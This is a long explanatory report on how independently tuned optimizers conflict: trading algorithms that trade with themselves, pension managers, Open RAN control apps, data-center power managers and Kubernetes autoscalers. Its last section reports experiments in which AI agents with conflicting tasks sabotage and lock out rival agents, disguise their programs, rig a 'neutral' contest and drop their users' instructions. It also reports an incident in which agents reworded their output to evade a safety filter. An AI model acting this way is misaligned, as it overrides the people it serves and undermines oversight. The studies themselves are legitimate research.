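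FINRA declined to set a permitted amount of self-trading, because firms could then self-trade freely below the limit. Even between unrelated algorithms, frequent self-trades can raise suspicion that they were intentional. Without that risk, the rule would encourage firms to put information barriers between their algorithms, which help show that the algorithms are unrelated but also prevent them from avoiding each other's orders.

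Penalties for self-trading without fraud have sometimes been small. Fortune's *Treasury traders will trade with themselves, when no one else will* (2015) reports that Tower Research Capital, a high-speed trading firm, paid a $65,000 fine in 2014 for not having measures to limit self-trading. FINRA last amended Rule 5210 in 2017, but the provision on self-trades remains in force.

### How much trading is self-trading?

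Some of the best public figures come from the market for US government debt on October 15, 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 that morning, the price of ten-year Treasury notes rose sharply and fell back without obvious news. The U.S. Department of the Treasury and other agencies used confidential trading records to calculate the share of trades that had the same firm on both sides. They looked at the cash market, where traders buy the notes themselves, and at futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the notes later.

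| Period | Cash market, 10-year notes | Futures, 10-year notes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison days | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| All of October 15 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| While the price rose | 14.9% | 11.5% |
| While the price fell back | 1.2% | 4.8% |

It is not surprising for a few percent of trades to be self-trades in a market with large firms. If a firm sends 20% of the resting orders and 20% of the incoming ones, and orders meet at random, it will be on both sides of 20% × 20% = 4% of trades. Nine more firms with 4% of orders each would add 9 × 0.16% = 1.4%, bringing the total to 5.4%, close to the figure for the cash market on comparison days. These ten firms would do 56% of the trading, which is plausible because principal trading firms did more than half, and the ten most active did over 90% of that.

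Chance could also explain the 14.9%, but only if one firm briefly dominated the market. One firm with 35% of the orders and nine with 5% each would produce 14.5%. Alternatively, the rising price may have led one of a firm's algorithms to buy while another offered to sell. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Most of the self-trades during the rise began with a buy order. Between 9:33 and 9:39, buyer-started self-trades in ten-year notes exceeded seller-started ones by about $160 million, almost a fifth of the whole market's surplus of buyer-started trades in those notes. In five-year notes, the share was about a third. Traders often treat such a surplus as a sign of demand, but the self-trades added nothing to any firm's holdings.

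The agencies did not determine whether self-trading helped move the price. Fortune says cause and effect are hard to separate, because high-speed firms were also trading more than usual that day. More trading by firms with several algorithms would produce more self-trades even if something else had moved the price.

Newer figures of this kind are scarce. In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, a set of rules for automated trading that would have produced statistics on self-trading in each futures contract, including how often exchanges' tools had prevented it. It withdrew the proposal in 2020.

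### Self-match prevention

Exchanges can stop self-trades before they happen. CME Group, which operates several American futures exchanges, lets a firm register an identifier and add it to orders from accounts with the same owner. If a buy order and a sell order with the same identifier would trade with each other, the matching engine cancels one of them. The firm can choose which, but by default the engine cancels the order that was already waiting and continues with the new one. Some exchanges can also cancel both orders, including the digital-currency exchange described in Bybit's *Self Match Prevention*.

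The choice matters to the two programs in the earlier example.

| Instruction | Market-making program | Trend program |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the resting order | Loses its place in the book | Buys 500 shares from the outside trader at $20.02 |
| Cancel the incoming order | Keeps its offer at $20.01 | Buys nothing |
| Cancel both | Loses its place in the book | Buys nothing |

With the first instruction, the trend program pays $5 more for its shares than in the self-trade, but the firm ends up owning 500 more shares. Whether that is better for the firm depends on which way the price moves, and the matching engine has no information about that. The instruction settles the conflict the same way every time, like the fixed priority between call waiting and call forwarding.

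CME Group's service for preventing a firm from trading with itself is free, and using it doesn't slow an order down because the matching engine checks every order for an identifier anyway. The identifier works across several of CME's markets and for orders that reach them through different brokers. But the service is optional, and a firm can set it up to suit its business. If a firm gives two desks different identifiers, the service won't prevent trades between them.

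Small details in how an exchange prevents self-trades can also let some through. On Bybit, an order's instruction to prevent self-trades stops applying once the order is in the book. If an incoming order from the same owner has no such instruction, the two orders trade with each other.

Futures exchanges have another gap because they create some orders by combining others. Suppose a firm's first program places an order to buy the March contract and sell the June contract as a pair. If an outsider wants to buy June, the exchange can combine the two orders into an implied order to buy March. If the firm's second program then sells March, it can trade with the March half of the first program's order. CME Group's service blocks a match between two orders for the same pair, but not a match that involves an implied order.

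A bigger limitation is that each exchange's tool checks only for orders that would trade with each other on that exchange. Suppose the trend program buys 500 shares from an outsider at $20.02 on one exchange while another of the firm's programs sells 500 to a different outsider at $20.00 on a second exchange. The firm's position hasn't changed, but it has lost $10 on the price difference and $3 in fees, at 0.3 cents a share. No tool cancels either order because the firm hasn't traded with itself, yet it loses $13 rather than 50 cents. The same can happen on a single exchange if the sale comes a minute before the purchase.

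Differences between exchanges make even basic self-match prevention harder to use. The Derivatives Market Institute for Standards, an industry body, published a common standard in November 2025. According to Mondo Visione's *Derivatives Market Institute For Standards Publishes Final Standard For Self-Match Prevention* (2025), the standard calls for registered identifiers, flexible settings and clear documentation of which orders each exchange's tool covers. Xetra's *T7 Release 14.0* (2025) announced an extended tool for the Frankfurt stock exchange, planned for December 1, 2025.

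Firms can look for the wider problem themselves because they have records of all their own trades. FINRA's *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices* (2015) recommends tools that monitor how several algorithms interact, and alerts based on the firm's total activity. It also suggests keeping a short description of each algorithm's purpose, so that supervisors can understand it without reading the code.

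### Opposite positions in one fund

Two teams in an investment fund can hold positions that cancel each other out for months without their orders ever trading with each other. Suppose Team A buys 100,000 shares at $50 because it expects the price to rise. Team B expects the price to fall, so it sells the same number short, meaning it borrows shares and sells them, planning to buy them back later for less. Six months later the price is $55, and both teams close their positions.

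Each purchase or sale costs 2 cents a share, and borrowing $5 million worth of shares for half a year at 1% a year costs $25,000. The fund pays each team a bonus of 15% of its trading gains before costs, and nothing if the team loses.

| | Team A | Team B | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading gain or loss | $500,000 | −$500,000 | $0 |
| Trading costs | −$4,000 | −$4,000 | −$8,000 |
| Cost of borrowing shares | $0 | −$25,000 | −$25,000 |
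| Bonus | −$75,000 | $0 | −$75,000 |
| Total | $421,000 | −$529,000 | −$108,000 |

The fund lost $108,000 on a stock in which its net position was always zero. If the price had fallen to $45, Team B would have received the bonus and the fund would have lost the same amount. The bonus is the largest cost because the fund pays one team for its gains but recovers nothing from the other for its losses.

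The firm could instead base bonuses on the two teams' combined result. That would save the $75,000, but Team A would get no bonus for a correct forecast and might leave for a fund that paid one.

Opposite positions can also be useful when the teams have different time horizons. Suppose Team B expects only a brief fall. The price drops to $48 in the first week, and Team B buys its shares back for a gain of $200,000. The price then climbs to $55, and Team A gains $500,000. Before costs and bonuses, the fund earns $700,000, which is $200,000 more than Team A would have earned alone. A manager looking at the positions on the first day couldn't have told this case from the wasteful one.

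### What separate managers cost

Pension funds have dealt with this problem for decades, because many divide their money among several outside managers. The fund is the owner, and its chief investment officer decides how much each manager gets. In *Optimal Decentralized Investment Management*, van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen (2008) study an officer who hires a separate manager for each type of asset. They find that three problems can together cause the officer large losses: managers ignore how their investments combine with the other managers' investments, the officer can't observe how much risk each manager is willing to take, and managers may plan for a different period than the fund does.

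A simplified calculation shows how the first loss arises. Suppose two managers each divide their money between cash and one type of asset. Both assets have an expected return of μ above cash and a volatility of σ, and their returns have a correlation of ρ. The fund values a portfolio at its expected extra return minus γ/2 times its variance, where γ measures how much it dislikes risk. A manager who considers only one asset invests

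x = μ / (γσ²).

An officer who chose both investments together would put

x* = μ / (γσ²(1 + ρ))

into each. With separate choices, the fund gets only 1 − ρ² of the value it could have had.

For example, let μ be 6%, σ 20%, γ 3 and ρ 0.5. Each manager puts an amount equal to 50% of the fund into the risky asset, while the best amount is 33%. The best portfolio is worth as much to the fund as a guaranteed extra return of 2% a year. The managers' portfolio is worth only 1.5%, so the fund loses a quarter of the benefit even though each manager made the right decision for their own part.

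When ρ is zero, nothing is lost. *The Efficiency of Decentralized Investment Management Systems* proves a related result for its own model, in which dividing the decisions is efficient only if the returns vary together in certain ways. When ρ is 1, as when both managers buy the same stock, the fund holds twice the right amount, and the additional risk cancels the entire benefit. Managers who agree can therefore also harm the fund, and a search for opposite positions wouldn't detect this.

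The officer can fix the problem in the example by telling each manager to invest a third less, without the managers having to communicate. Real funds seem to do something similar. Blake, Rossi and colleagues (2015), in *Decentralization in Pension Fund Management*, examined 2,385 British pension funds from 1984 to 2004 and found that funds reduced their overall risk after moving to several managers. But the officer needs a good estimate of the correlation and of each manager's attitude to risk, and van Binsbergen and colleagues assume that the officer can't observe that attitude.

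### Why owners keep managers apart

Despite these costs, British pension funds moved strongly toward separate managers. In 1984, "balanced" managers, who invested in every type of asset, held about 99% of the funds' mandates for British shares. By 2004 they held about 12%. Blake and colleagues found no fund that had replaced a single specialist with a single balanced manager.

One reason is that specialists can learn more about their own field. From 1994 to 2004, specialists in British shares earned 0.79% a year more than expected given their risks, and specialists in foreign shares earned 1.97% more. When the managers' attempts to time the market are included, specialists did better than balanced managers in all three main asset types. These returns are before fees, which Blake and colleagues estimated from other data at 0.41% a year for specialists in foreign shares and 0.24% for balanced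 managers.

Sharpe's *Decentralized Investment Management* (1980) gave the practice its name. As Blake and colleagues explain, Sharpe distinguished diversification of style, in which managers use different methods, from diversification of judgment, in which several managers analyze the same securities. Diversification of judgment protects an owner who doesn't know which manager is good. Suppose each manager's skill adds or subtracts an unpredictable amount with a standard deviation of 2% a year. If the owner splits the money equally between two managers whose errors are independent, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4%. The average result stays the same, but a bad choice of manager does less damage.

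This protection depends on the managers' independence. If Team B could see Team A's positions and copied them, the fund would be relying on a single opinion. The same is true of trading algorithms, so a firm has a reason to keep them separate even when it could easily connect them.

Large funds have a further reason to hire several managers, because a manager with too much money moves prices when trading. A fund with ten times the average amount in British shares was 18% more likely to change from one manager to several. Competition may also make managers work harder, since the owner can compare their results. Blake and colleagues conclude that competition between specialists improves performance, but their estimates support this clearly only for British bonds. For British shares run by balanced managers, having more managers was associated with slightly worse results. The funds chose when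 to add managers, so other differences between the funds may explain part of the pattern.

An owner can keep some of these benefits and avoid some of the costs by letting teams decide separately and combining their orders before they reach the market. In the fund with two teams, a central desk could record Team B's short sale as a loan and sale of Team A's shares. If the teams opened and closed their positions at the same times, this would save the $8,000 in trading costs and the $25,000 for borrowing. Each team would keep its own record, and neither would need to see the other's positions. The fund would still pay the $75,000 bonus. Such a desk would be harder to use with high-speed algorithms, because even a brief wait for an opposite order could mean missing the intended price.

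## What happens when many optimizers share a mobile network or a computing cluster?

A trading firm that writes its own algorithms can read their code after two of them clash. A mobile operator may not be able to, because its control programs can come from several suppliers, most of whom keep their source code private. Many of these programs also contain trained models, so even with the code, the operator couldn't predict how they would behave in a given situation.

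These programs fall somewhere between thermostats and AI agents. Like a thermostat, each one can only change a few known settings to improve a few measured quantities. Unlike a thermostat, which follows a fixed rule that an engineer can write on one line, a trained program has learned its rule from data. Testing each program beforehand helps only partly. Cinemre (2025) notes that the specifications for one kind of mobile network require suppliers to train and validate such programs offline, yet the programs can still conflict when network conditions change.

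### Control applications in Open RAN

The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects to phones, and it includes the antennas and base stations. Open RAN is a design with standard interfaces between the parts, so that an operator can combine equipment and software from different suppliers. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, publishes the specifications.

The operator can install control applications much as a phone's owner installs apps. Fast applications, called xApps, repeat their control loop every 10 milliseconds to one second, while slower ones, called rApps, may change settings once an hour. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) reports more than 2,000 adjustable parameters per cell, which is the area that one base station antenna covers.

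The specifications name three kinds of conflict between xApps: direct, indirect and implicit.

In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter. For example, a coverage application might set a cell's transmission power to 20 watts because phones at the edge have a weak signal, while an energy-saving application sets it to 5 watts because the cell has few users. If each application responds to the other's change, the power goes up and down indefinitely. Wadud and colleagues cite a test in which a speed application and an energy-saving application halved the network's throughput once their decisions began to oscillate.

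In an indirect conflict, the applications set different parameters that affect the same quantity. Wadud and colleagues give the example of a coverage application that changes the tilt of an antenna and thereby increases the number of dropped calls, which a mobility application is supposed to keep low. Here is how that could happen on a road from cell A to cell B:

1. The two signals are equally strong 1,000 metres from A's antenna. For every 50 metres beyond that point, B gains one decibel on A.
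2. The mobility application makes phones switch when B is 3 decibels stronger, which happens at 1,150 metres. This works well because a hill blocks A's signal at 1,200 metres.
3. The coverage application tilts A's antenna upward to reach more distant phones, which makes A's signal 6 decibels stronger along this part of the road.
4. Phones would now switch at 1,450 metres. They lose A's signal behind the hill first, and calls drop.

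The mobility application never touches the tilt, and the coverage application doesn't measure dropped calls.

An implicit conflict occurs when changing a parameter has a side effect on a quantity with no evident link to it. Wadud and colleagues illustrate this with load balancing and energy saving. Suppose cell A has 100 phones but can serve only 80 well, while its neighbour B has 20. The load-balancing application makes phones more likely to connect to B, and 30 move there. Meanwhile, the energy-saving application lowers B's power because B had only 20 phones when it last checked. Twenty of the phones that moved are now out of B's range and reconnect to A, which then has 90 phones and is overloaded again. The load-balancing application may respond by sending them back to B.

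An experienced radio engineer might well have predicted this. Wadud and colleagues complain that the official definitions are unclear, particularly on the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts, and other researchers draw the line elsewhere. In *ZODIAC* (2026), a conflict is implicit when each application respects its own limits but their combined actions break a hidden limit of the whole system. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) uses the most practical definition, calling a conflict implicit when an observed effect is missing from the operator's list of known effects. By that definition, the conflict over cell B stops being implicit once somebody adds "B's power affects A's load" to the list.

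### Finding conflicts from lists

Detecting direct conflicts requires only a list of which application sets which parameter. The O-RAN Software Community, which develops open-source software for these networks, built a conflict manager on this principle. According to its *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023), the manager stores the latest setting that any application requested for a phone and deletes it after a set time. An application can query the manager to check whether a planned change would contradict a stored setting. This check is optional, so the manager can't stop an application that skips it.

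The developers left indirect conflicts for later because the manager would first have to identify which parameters are related. Standards in this area are also recent. The O-RAN Alliance announced its first technical report on conflicts between xApps in October 2024, in *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024*.

Wadud and colleagues add two more lists. The first records which quantities each parameter affects, and the second records which quantities each application is responsible for. When dropped calls in cell A exceed the limit, the detector looks up the latest changes and finds the new antenna tilt. The lists show that tilt affects dropped calls, that the coverage application sets the tilt, and that the mobility application is responsible for dropped calls. The detector therefore reports an indirect conflict. If nobody had recorded that tilt affects dropped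 calls, the detector would have found the tilt change and the excess dropped calls but no known connection between them.

They also trained machine-learning models to do this classification. The models were 3.2 times as fast as fixed rules and almost perfectly accurate in tests that included artificial networks with 5 to 50 applications and a simulation based on cell locations in Dublin. In the artificial networks, the program that generated the conflicts also supplied the correct labels, so high accuracy there shows that the models can quickly recognize known patterns but doesn't show that they can discover unknown links.

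A list of which programs write each parameter can also miss a conflict that arises within a single application. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) describes an xApp that receives policies from two slower applications. The xApp could carry out either policy alone, but it can't satisfy both under current conditions. The list shows no conflict because only one program writes the parameter.

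### A trial with five phones

In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on real radio equipment. They divided one 5G cell into three slices, which are shares of capacity for different groups of users, and connected five ordinary smartphones.

A slicing application started by giving three slices shares of 34%, 33% and 33%. If a slice used less than half its share, the application cut that share by a quarter. If a slice was full, the application added five percentage points to its share, provided enough spare capacity was available. A separate scheduling application guaranteed one phone in each slice 40% of the cell's capacity. Both applications recorded their commands in a shared log, which the detector checked for contradictions.

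| Researchers' label | What the detector looked for | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A phone's guarantee is larger than its slice | 147 |
| Indirect | The guarantees add up to more than 100% | 49 |
| Implicit | A slice's share changes at least four times within a set period | 11 |

The run lasted 17 minutes, or 276 cycles of the slicing application. The detector worked, but its counts are a poor measure of how often such conflicts occur. No slice could exceed 39%, so every 40% guarantee was too large, and three of them always added up to 120%. The detector also ignored repeats of the same conflict for 20 seconds. About 51 such periods fit in 17 minutes, which is close to the 49 indirect episodes. Three slices with 49 episodes each make 147.

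The 11 implicit episodes may not be conflicts. The slicing application was the only program that set the slices' shares, and it was responding to uneven traffic. It could have changed a share four times without influence from the scheduling application.

The contradictory commands in the trial did not necessarily cause harm, because the base station treated a slice's limit as a rough weight. In the first 150 cycles, slices used more than their limit 39% of the time, so a phone with a 40% guarantee in a slice limited to 39% might still have received all the capacity it needed. To find out, the operator has to measure what the phones receive as well as read the commands.

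### Profiling applications before installation

An operator wants to find conflicts before its customers do. *Open RAN Conflict Agents* (Kwon and Zhang, 2026) examines PACIFISTA, a method that builds a statistical profile of each application in a test environment. Like the recorded signatures of telephone features, these profiles don't require access to the source code.

A profile shows how often an application chooses a value at or below each possible level. Suppose two applications divide a cell's capacity into blocks. One gives video users 60 blocks or fewer in 20% of its decisions, and the other does so in 90%. The large gap at 60 suggests that the applications will often disagree, and the operator can refuse to install them together. If the profiles are nearly the same, a conflict looks less likely.

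Comparing the two applications' profiles leaves out timing. Two applications that each choose 60 blocks half the time and 120 the other half have identical profiles, even if one always chooses 60 when the other chooses 120.

Profiles also depend on the test conditions. Kwon and Zhang compared an application that maximized the speed of ordinary data with one that minimized delays for urgent data. Their profiles were similar in one environment but very different in another with a different load and traffic pattern. PACIFISTA therefore keeps separate profiles for each environment. But when Kwon and Zhang left one environment out of the training data, the method predicted the network's speed there poorly.

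Kwon and Zhang's system, ORCA, uses language models to estimate how strongly each parameter affects each quantity in an unfamiliar environment. The estimates are based on measurements from known environments and on technical specifications. Producing a new set takes about 33 seconds, after which the system can approve or reject a requested change in under a millisecond. Kwon and Zhang tested ORCA on 32 categories of environment. By one measure, its errors were 60.7% smaller than those from simple extrapolation, and by another, they were 65.1% smaller than those of a language model without the additional structure. The test treated the results of SHAP, a standard statistical method, as the correct answers. SHAP relies on a trained model of the network, so mistakes in that model would also affect the comparison.

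Another approach is to learn the links from an operating network. *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (2026) divides this into learning which things affect each other, drawing the results as a graph, and searching the graph for conflicts. This is difficult because things can change together without one causing the other. If the energy-saving application lowers the power only at night, power and traffic will fall together every night, even if the lower power drives no users away.

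An experiment can separate the two. The operator runs the network with neither application, with each one alone, and with both, in random order. Suppose 1.0% of calls drop with neither application, 0.8% with load balancing alone, 1.1% with energy saving alone, and 2.4% with both. If the effects added up, 0.9% of calls would drop with both, so the combination accounts for an extra 1.5 percentage points. This calculation works even if nobody knows how the conflict arises. But ten applications make 45 pairs to test, and Wadud and colleagues point out that safety and reliability requirements limit experiments on live networks.

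### Power managers in a data center

Computing clusters had this problem before Open RAN existed. Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues studied five kinds of power manager that companies could already buy in *No “Power” Struggles* (2008). An efficiency controller slows a processor when its load is low. A server manager slows the processor when the server exceeds its power budget. Two more managers set power budgets, one for an enclosure of servers and one for a larger group. The fifth moves virtual machines, which are programs that act as separate computers, onto fewer servers and switches off the rest.

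The efficiency controller and the server manager both set the processor's speed. When a busy server exceeds its power budget, the server manager lowers the speed. This makes the processor even busier, so the efficiency controller raises the speed again. In the standard settings used by Raghavendra and colleagues, the efficiency controller acted five times as often as the server manager, so it had many chances to undo the reduction. When they ran the two managers without coordination on a real server under sustained heavy load, the server went into thermal failover, an emergency response to overheating.

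The manager that moves virtual machines can cause a different loop. Suppose a server's programs need 90% of its full capacity, but a power limit has slowed it to 60%. The programs can use only 60%, so the server appears to have 40% to spare. The manager moves another program there, and all of them get slower. A list of which settings each system controls would not reveal this problem, because the manager never changes a processor's speed. The power limit affects the manager by changing what its measurement of spare capacity means.

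Raghavendra and colleagues fixed the first conflict by letting only the efficiency controller set the processor's speed. This controller aims to keep the processor busy for a target share of the time, which the server manager can now change. If a program needs 625 MHz and the target is 75%, the processor runs at about 833 MHz. Raising the target to 89% lowers the speed to about 700 MHz and saves power. To prevent the other loop, they provided power budgets, reports of violations, and usage figures corrected for processor speed to the manager that moves virtual machines.

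They considered putting all five managers into one central program but thought it impractical, partly because different suppliers made them. Instead, they tested the coordinated managers in a simulation of 180 servers, using records of real server use from nine companies. These are some of the results for one type of server, compared with no power management:

| Arrangement | Power saved | Performance lost | Violations of server power budgets |
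|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 64% | 3% | 5% |
| Uncoordinated | 72% | 12% | 8% |
| Coordinated, but virtual machines move without regard to budgets | 76% | 8% | 23% |
| Coordinated, but without corrected usage figures | 56% | 2% | 3% |

The uncoordinated managers saved more electricity, so an owner who looked only at the electricity bill would have preferred them. But much of the harm from their conflict was that programs ran more slowly. On another type of server, coordination cut the performance loss from 19% to 6%, but violations of server budgets rose from 1% to 7%.

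Tighter budgets made coordination more valuable. With the strictest budgets on the first type of server, the uncoordinated managers violated server budgets 28% of the time, compared with 2% for the coordinated ones. However, the coordinated managers saved less power, 46% compared with 73%.

### Two autoscalers and one measure

Programs from a single project can conflict in the same way. Kubernetes is widely used open-source software for running programs on clusters. Its horizontal autoscaler changes how many copies of a program run, while its vertical autoscaler changes how much processor time and memory each copy reserves. The documentation page *Known limitations* warns against using both autoscalers on the same measure, either processor use or memory use.

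The reason lies in how the horizontal autoscaler measures use. It can divide the processor time a copy uses by the amount the copy has reserved, and the vertical autoscaler changes that reserved amount. The horizontal autoscaler then calculates

new number of copies = current number × measured use ÷ target use,

rounded up. Suppose a program constantly needs two processor cores in total, the target is 50%, and the vertical autoscaler reserves 20% more than each copy uses.

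| Step | Copies | Cores used per copy | Cores reserved per copy | Measured use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Horizontal autoscaler adds copies | 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Vertical autoscaler shrinks the reservations | 8 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |
| Horizontal autoscaler adds copies | 14 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 48% |
| Vertical autoscaler shrinks the reservations | 14 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 83% |
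| Horizontal autoscaler adds copies | 24 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 49% |

The work hasn't changed, but the number of copies has grown from 4 to 24, and it will keep growing until it reaches a limit. Each copy needs some memory and time to start, and according to *Known limitations*, the vertical autoscaler has to recreate a copy to change that copy's reservation. If the vertical autoscaler reserved three times what each copy used, measured use would return to 33% of the reservation after each change, and the horizontal autoscaler would keep removing copies instead of adding them.

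The loop may be slow in practice. Gardener's *Shoot Pod Autoscaling Best Practices*, guidance from an open-source project that manages Kubernetes clusters, recommends the horizontal autoscaler for short-term changes in load and the vertical one for longer-term trends. An engineer who watches the cluster for an hour might therefore see nothing wrong.

The two autoscalers write different settings, so a list of which system writes each setting would show no conflict. A list that also includes what each one reads would reveal the loop, because each autoscaler changes a number that the other uses. *Known limitations* allows the combination if, for example, the horizontal autoscaler uses processor time and the vertical one manages only memory. Adding copies may still reduce the memory each copy needs, and the vertical autoscaler may then reserve less. But the horizontal autoscaler doesn't use the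 memory reservation in its calculation, so the change doesn't make it add more copies.

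## What have AI agents done when given conflicting tasks?

Two Kubernetes autoscalers can do each other only limited harm because they can only change a few numbers. An AI agent with a command line can investigate when something keeps undoing its work, send a message, ask a person or shut down the other program. Researchers published several experiments on this in 2026, and Anthropic has described an accident with its own agents.

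### Three languages for one program

Anthropic's experiment with three target languages used four virtual machines. One held the Python backend of an application, and each of the others ran one agent. All three agents in a run were copies of the same model. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model.

An agent that had installed a Rust version of the program could later find a TypeScript or Go version in its place. Every model in the test quickly treated the other agents as deliberate opponents, although those agents were only following their own instructions. The agents began to stop one another's programs and to protect and disguise their own. In many runs, one agent ended the fight by removing the others' access to the machine. A Mythos Preview agent wrote in its reasoning that this might harm real colleagues, but it weighed that risk against an endless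 fight that would make the program unusable.

The researchers sorted the runs into four outcomes. The last column below is an inference from their definitions, because they didn't score each outcome's value to the owner.

| Outcome | What the agents did | What the owner is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | A program in the winner's language |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to go on | A program in the remaining agent's language |
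| Truce | All the agents agreed to stop, or agreed on another way to settle | Whatever the agreement provides |
| Not settled | The agents never resolved the conflict | A program that may change again at any moment |

Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce most often, in 98% of its runs (about 118 of 120).

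That figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic found that its strongest models often did this, and warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. A brief lockout does no lasting damage on a test machine, but on a company's live server it could interrupt service to customers.

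In the better truces, the agents worked out that the others had different instructions. They removed their sabotage, left notes explaining the situation and asked for a human to step in. This is probably the best an agent can do here, since only the owner can decide which instructions to drop.

In other truces, the agents settled the conflict without the owner. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents arranged a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In its reasoning in one run, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favor Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the program and stopped following their users' instructions. The run would count as a truce even if the owner had wanted TypeScript because its employees could maintain it, and now had a fast program that none of them could repair.

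### A real accident

Behavior Anthropic had seen in real deployment inspired the experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' testing published two months earlier, describes a similar event inside the company. Mythos 5 agents were working on math problems, and a faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many agents stopped the others' programs and tried to protect their own with disguises and decoys.

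These agents' instructions did not contradict each other, so the owner could have prevented the conflict by giving each agent its own directory, without choosing between goals. In the experiment with three languages, however, separate directories would have produced three programs, and somebody would still have had to pick one.

In their reasoning, some of the agents also wrongly blamed the problem on a safety filter that they thought reacted to certain keywords, so they changed their vocabulary to get around it. An engineer who read only one agent's records might have made the same mistake and started repairing the filter.

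Anthropic found this one instance by automatically monitoring most of its internal traffic, and reports that such fights occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's monitored responses. But most of those responses presumably came from agents that didn't share a workspace with a rival, so the figure is weak evidence about the risk for agents that do.

Better-known incidents of 2026 involved AI agents that shared a goal, not agents with conflicting tasks. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions a group of agents that hijacked a public wiki and an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper notes that the agents misbehaved despite their shared goal. The harm also fell on outsiders, not on the agents' owner.

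### Agents that make the same choice

The agents that flooded a job queue in Anthropic's other test didn't have contradictory instructions either. In the run with 2.4 million requests, the system accepted about one job for every 20,500 requests. About 22 background programs, each sending 30 requests a second, could send all 2.4 million in an hour.

Anthropic says the flood happened partly because copies of one model tend to choose the same action in the same situation, even when they have thousands of options. In another test, 18 of 30 agents gave the same name to their own versions of a shared program. People waiting for a slot in a queue would probably try different approaches, and some would leave and come back later.

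Agents behaved less uniformly when Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 of them 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together. Each group had a message forum and a shared code repository. To change the shared code, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposed change that someone then merges or rejects. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

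Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because they stayed out of each other's files. The researchers measured code sharing as the proportion of a file that other agents wrote, so if an agent wrote 95 of a file's 100 lines, the score is 5%. The median agent running these newer models wrote nearly all of each file it worked on. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both merged a high proportion of their changes and shared a fair amount of code.

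Keeping to separate files prevents collisions without any messages, much like giving one program sole use of the server every night, but it can also prevent useful collaboration. The games were poor because they didn't run at a speed people could follow and their screens were hard to understand. Naming one agent as chief executive made little difference, so merging more changes evidently doesn't guarantee a better product.

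### Two requests for the same code

Agents can't keep to separate files when two people want changes to the same line. Suppose one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants the option of sorting it in descending order. Each asks their own agent, and both agents replace the line that sorts the list. A single line could do both, but neither agent has a reason to write it.

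To study such cases, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues built 155 pairs of requests for *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026). They call 85 of the pairs contradictory, although a solution to both requests always exists. They selected these pairs with checks that closely resemble the telephone engineers' test for feature interactions: a solution to each request had to pass its own tests alone, the two solutions had to fail when a program merged them, and a third solution written for both requests had to pass all the tests. In the other 70 pairs, called complementary, the agents have to agree on a shared detail, such as whether one part of the program passes a list or a dictionary to another.

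The figures below show how often the final code met both requests. The last two columns are averages over tests with three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| One agent with both requests and the tests | 98% | 100% | 96% | 97% |
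| Two agents unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |

The single agent also failed on 38% of the contradictory pairs, so these tasks are hard even when one agent handles both requests. Dividing them between two agents raised the failure rate by another 46 percentage points. Each agent usually passed the tests for its own request, so both developers would have seen passing tests until somebody combined the code.

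One agent given both requests does much better, so by Ui's test most of the extra failures come from information being split between agents. Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and giving them a way to communicate recovered only a small part of the loss, at extra cost. Their messages were generally about the right subject, but the agents read them too late or never, or agreed on a design and didn't follow it.

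The agents did better when they took turns, and about half of the pairs succeeded. The second agent could see the first one's finished code, so it didn't depend on a message. Mediratta and colleagues consider this unrealistic for large projects because a hundred agents would have to wait for each other.

### One budget for many users

*Worse Together* studies the more familiar problem of several people's agents needing the same limited resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers leave jobs to run overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. In one example, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Each agent starts with one researcher's account of what is urgent. If the researchers work for one laboratory, the laboratory is the owner and wants the most valuable jobs finished.

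Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, a single agent with everybody's requests, with teams that had one agent per researcher. They scored each night by the value of the finished jobs, as a share of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

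Teams lost some of this value because many agents did nothing at all, rather than because they fought. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also used tokens on jobs they never finished.

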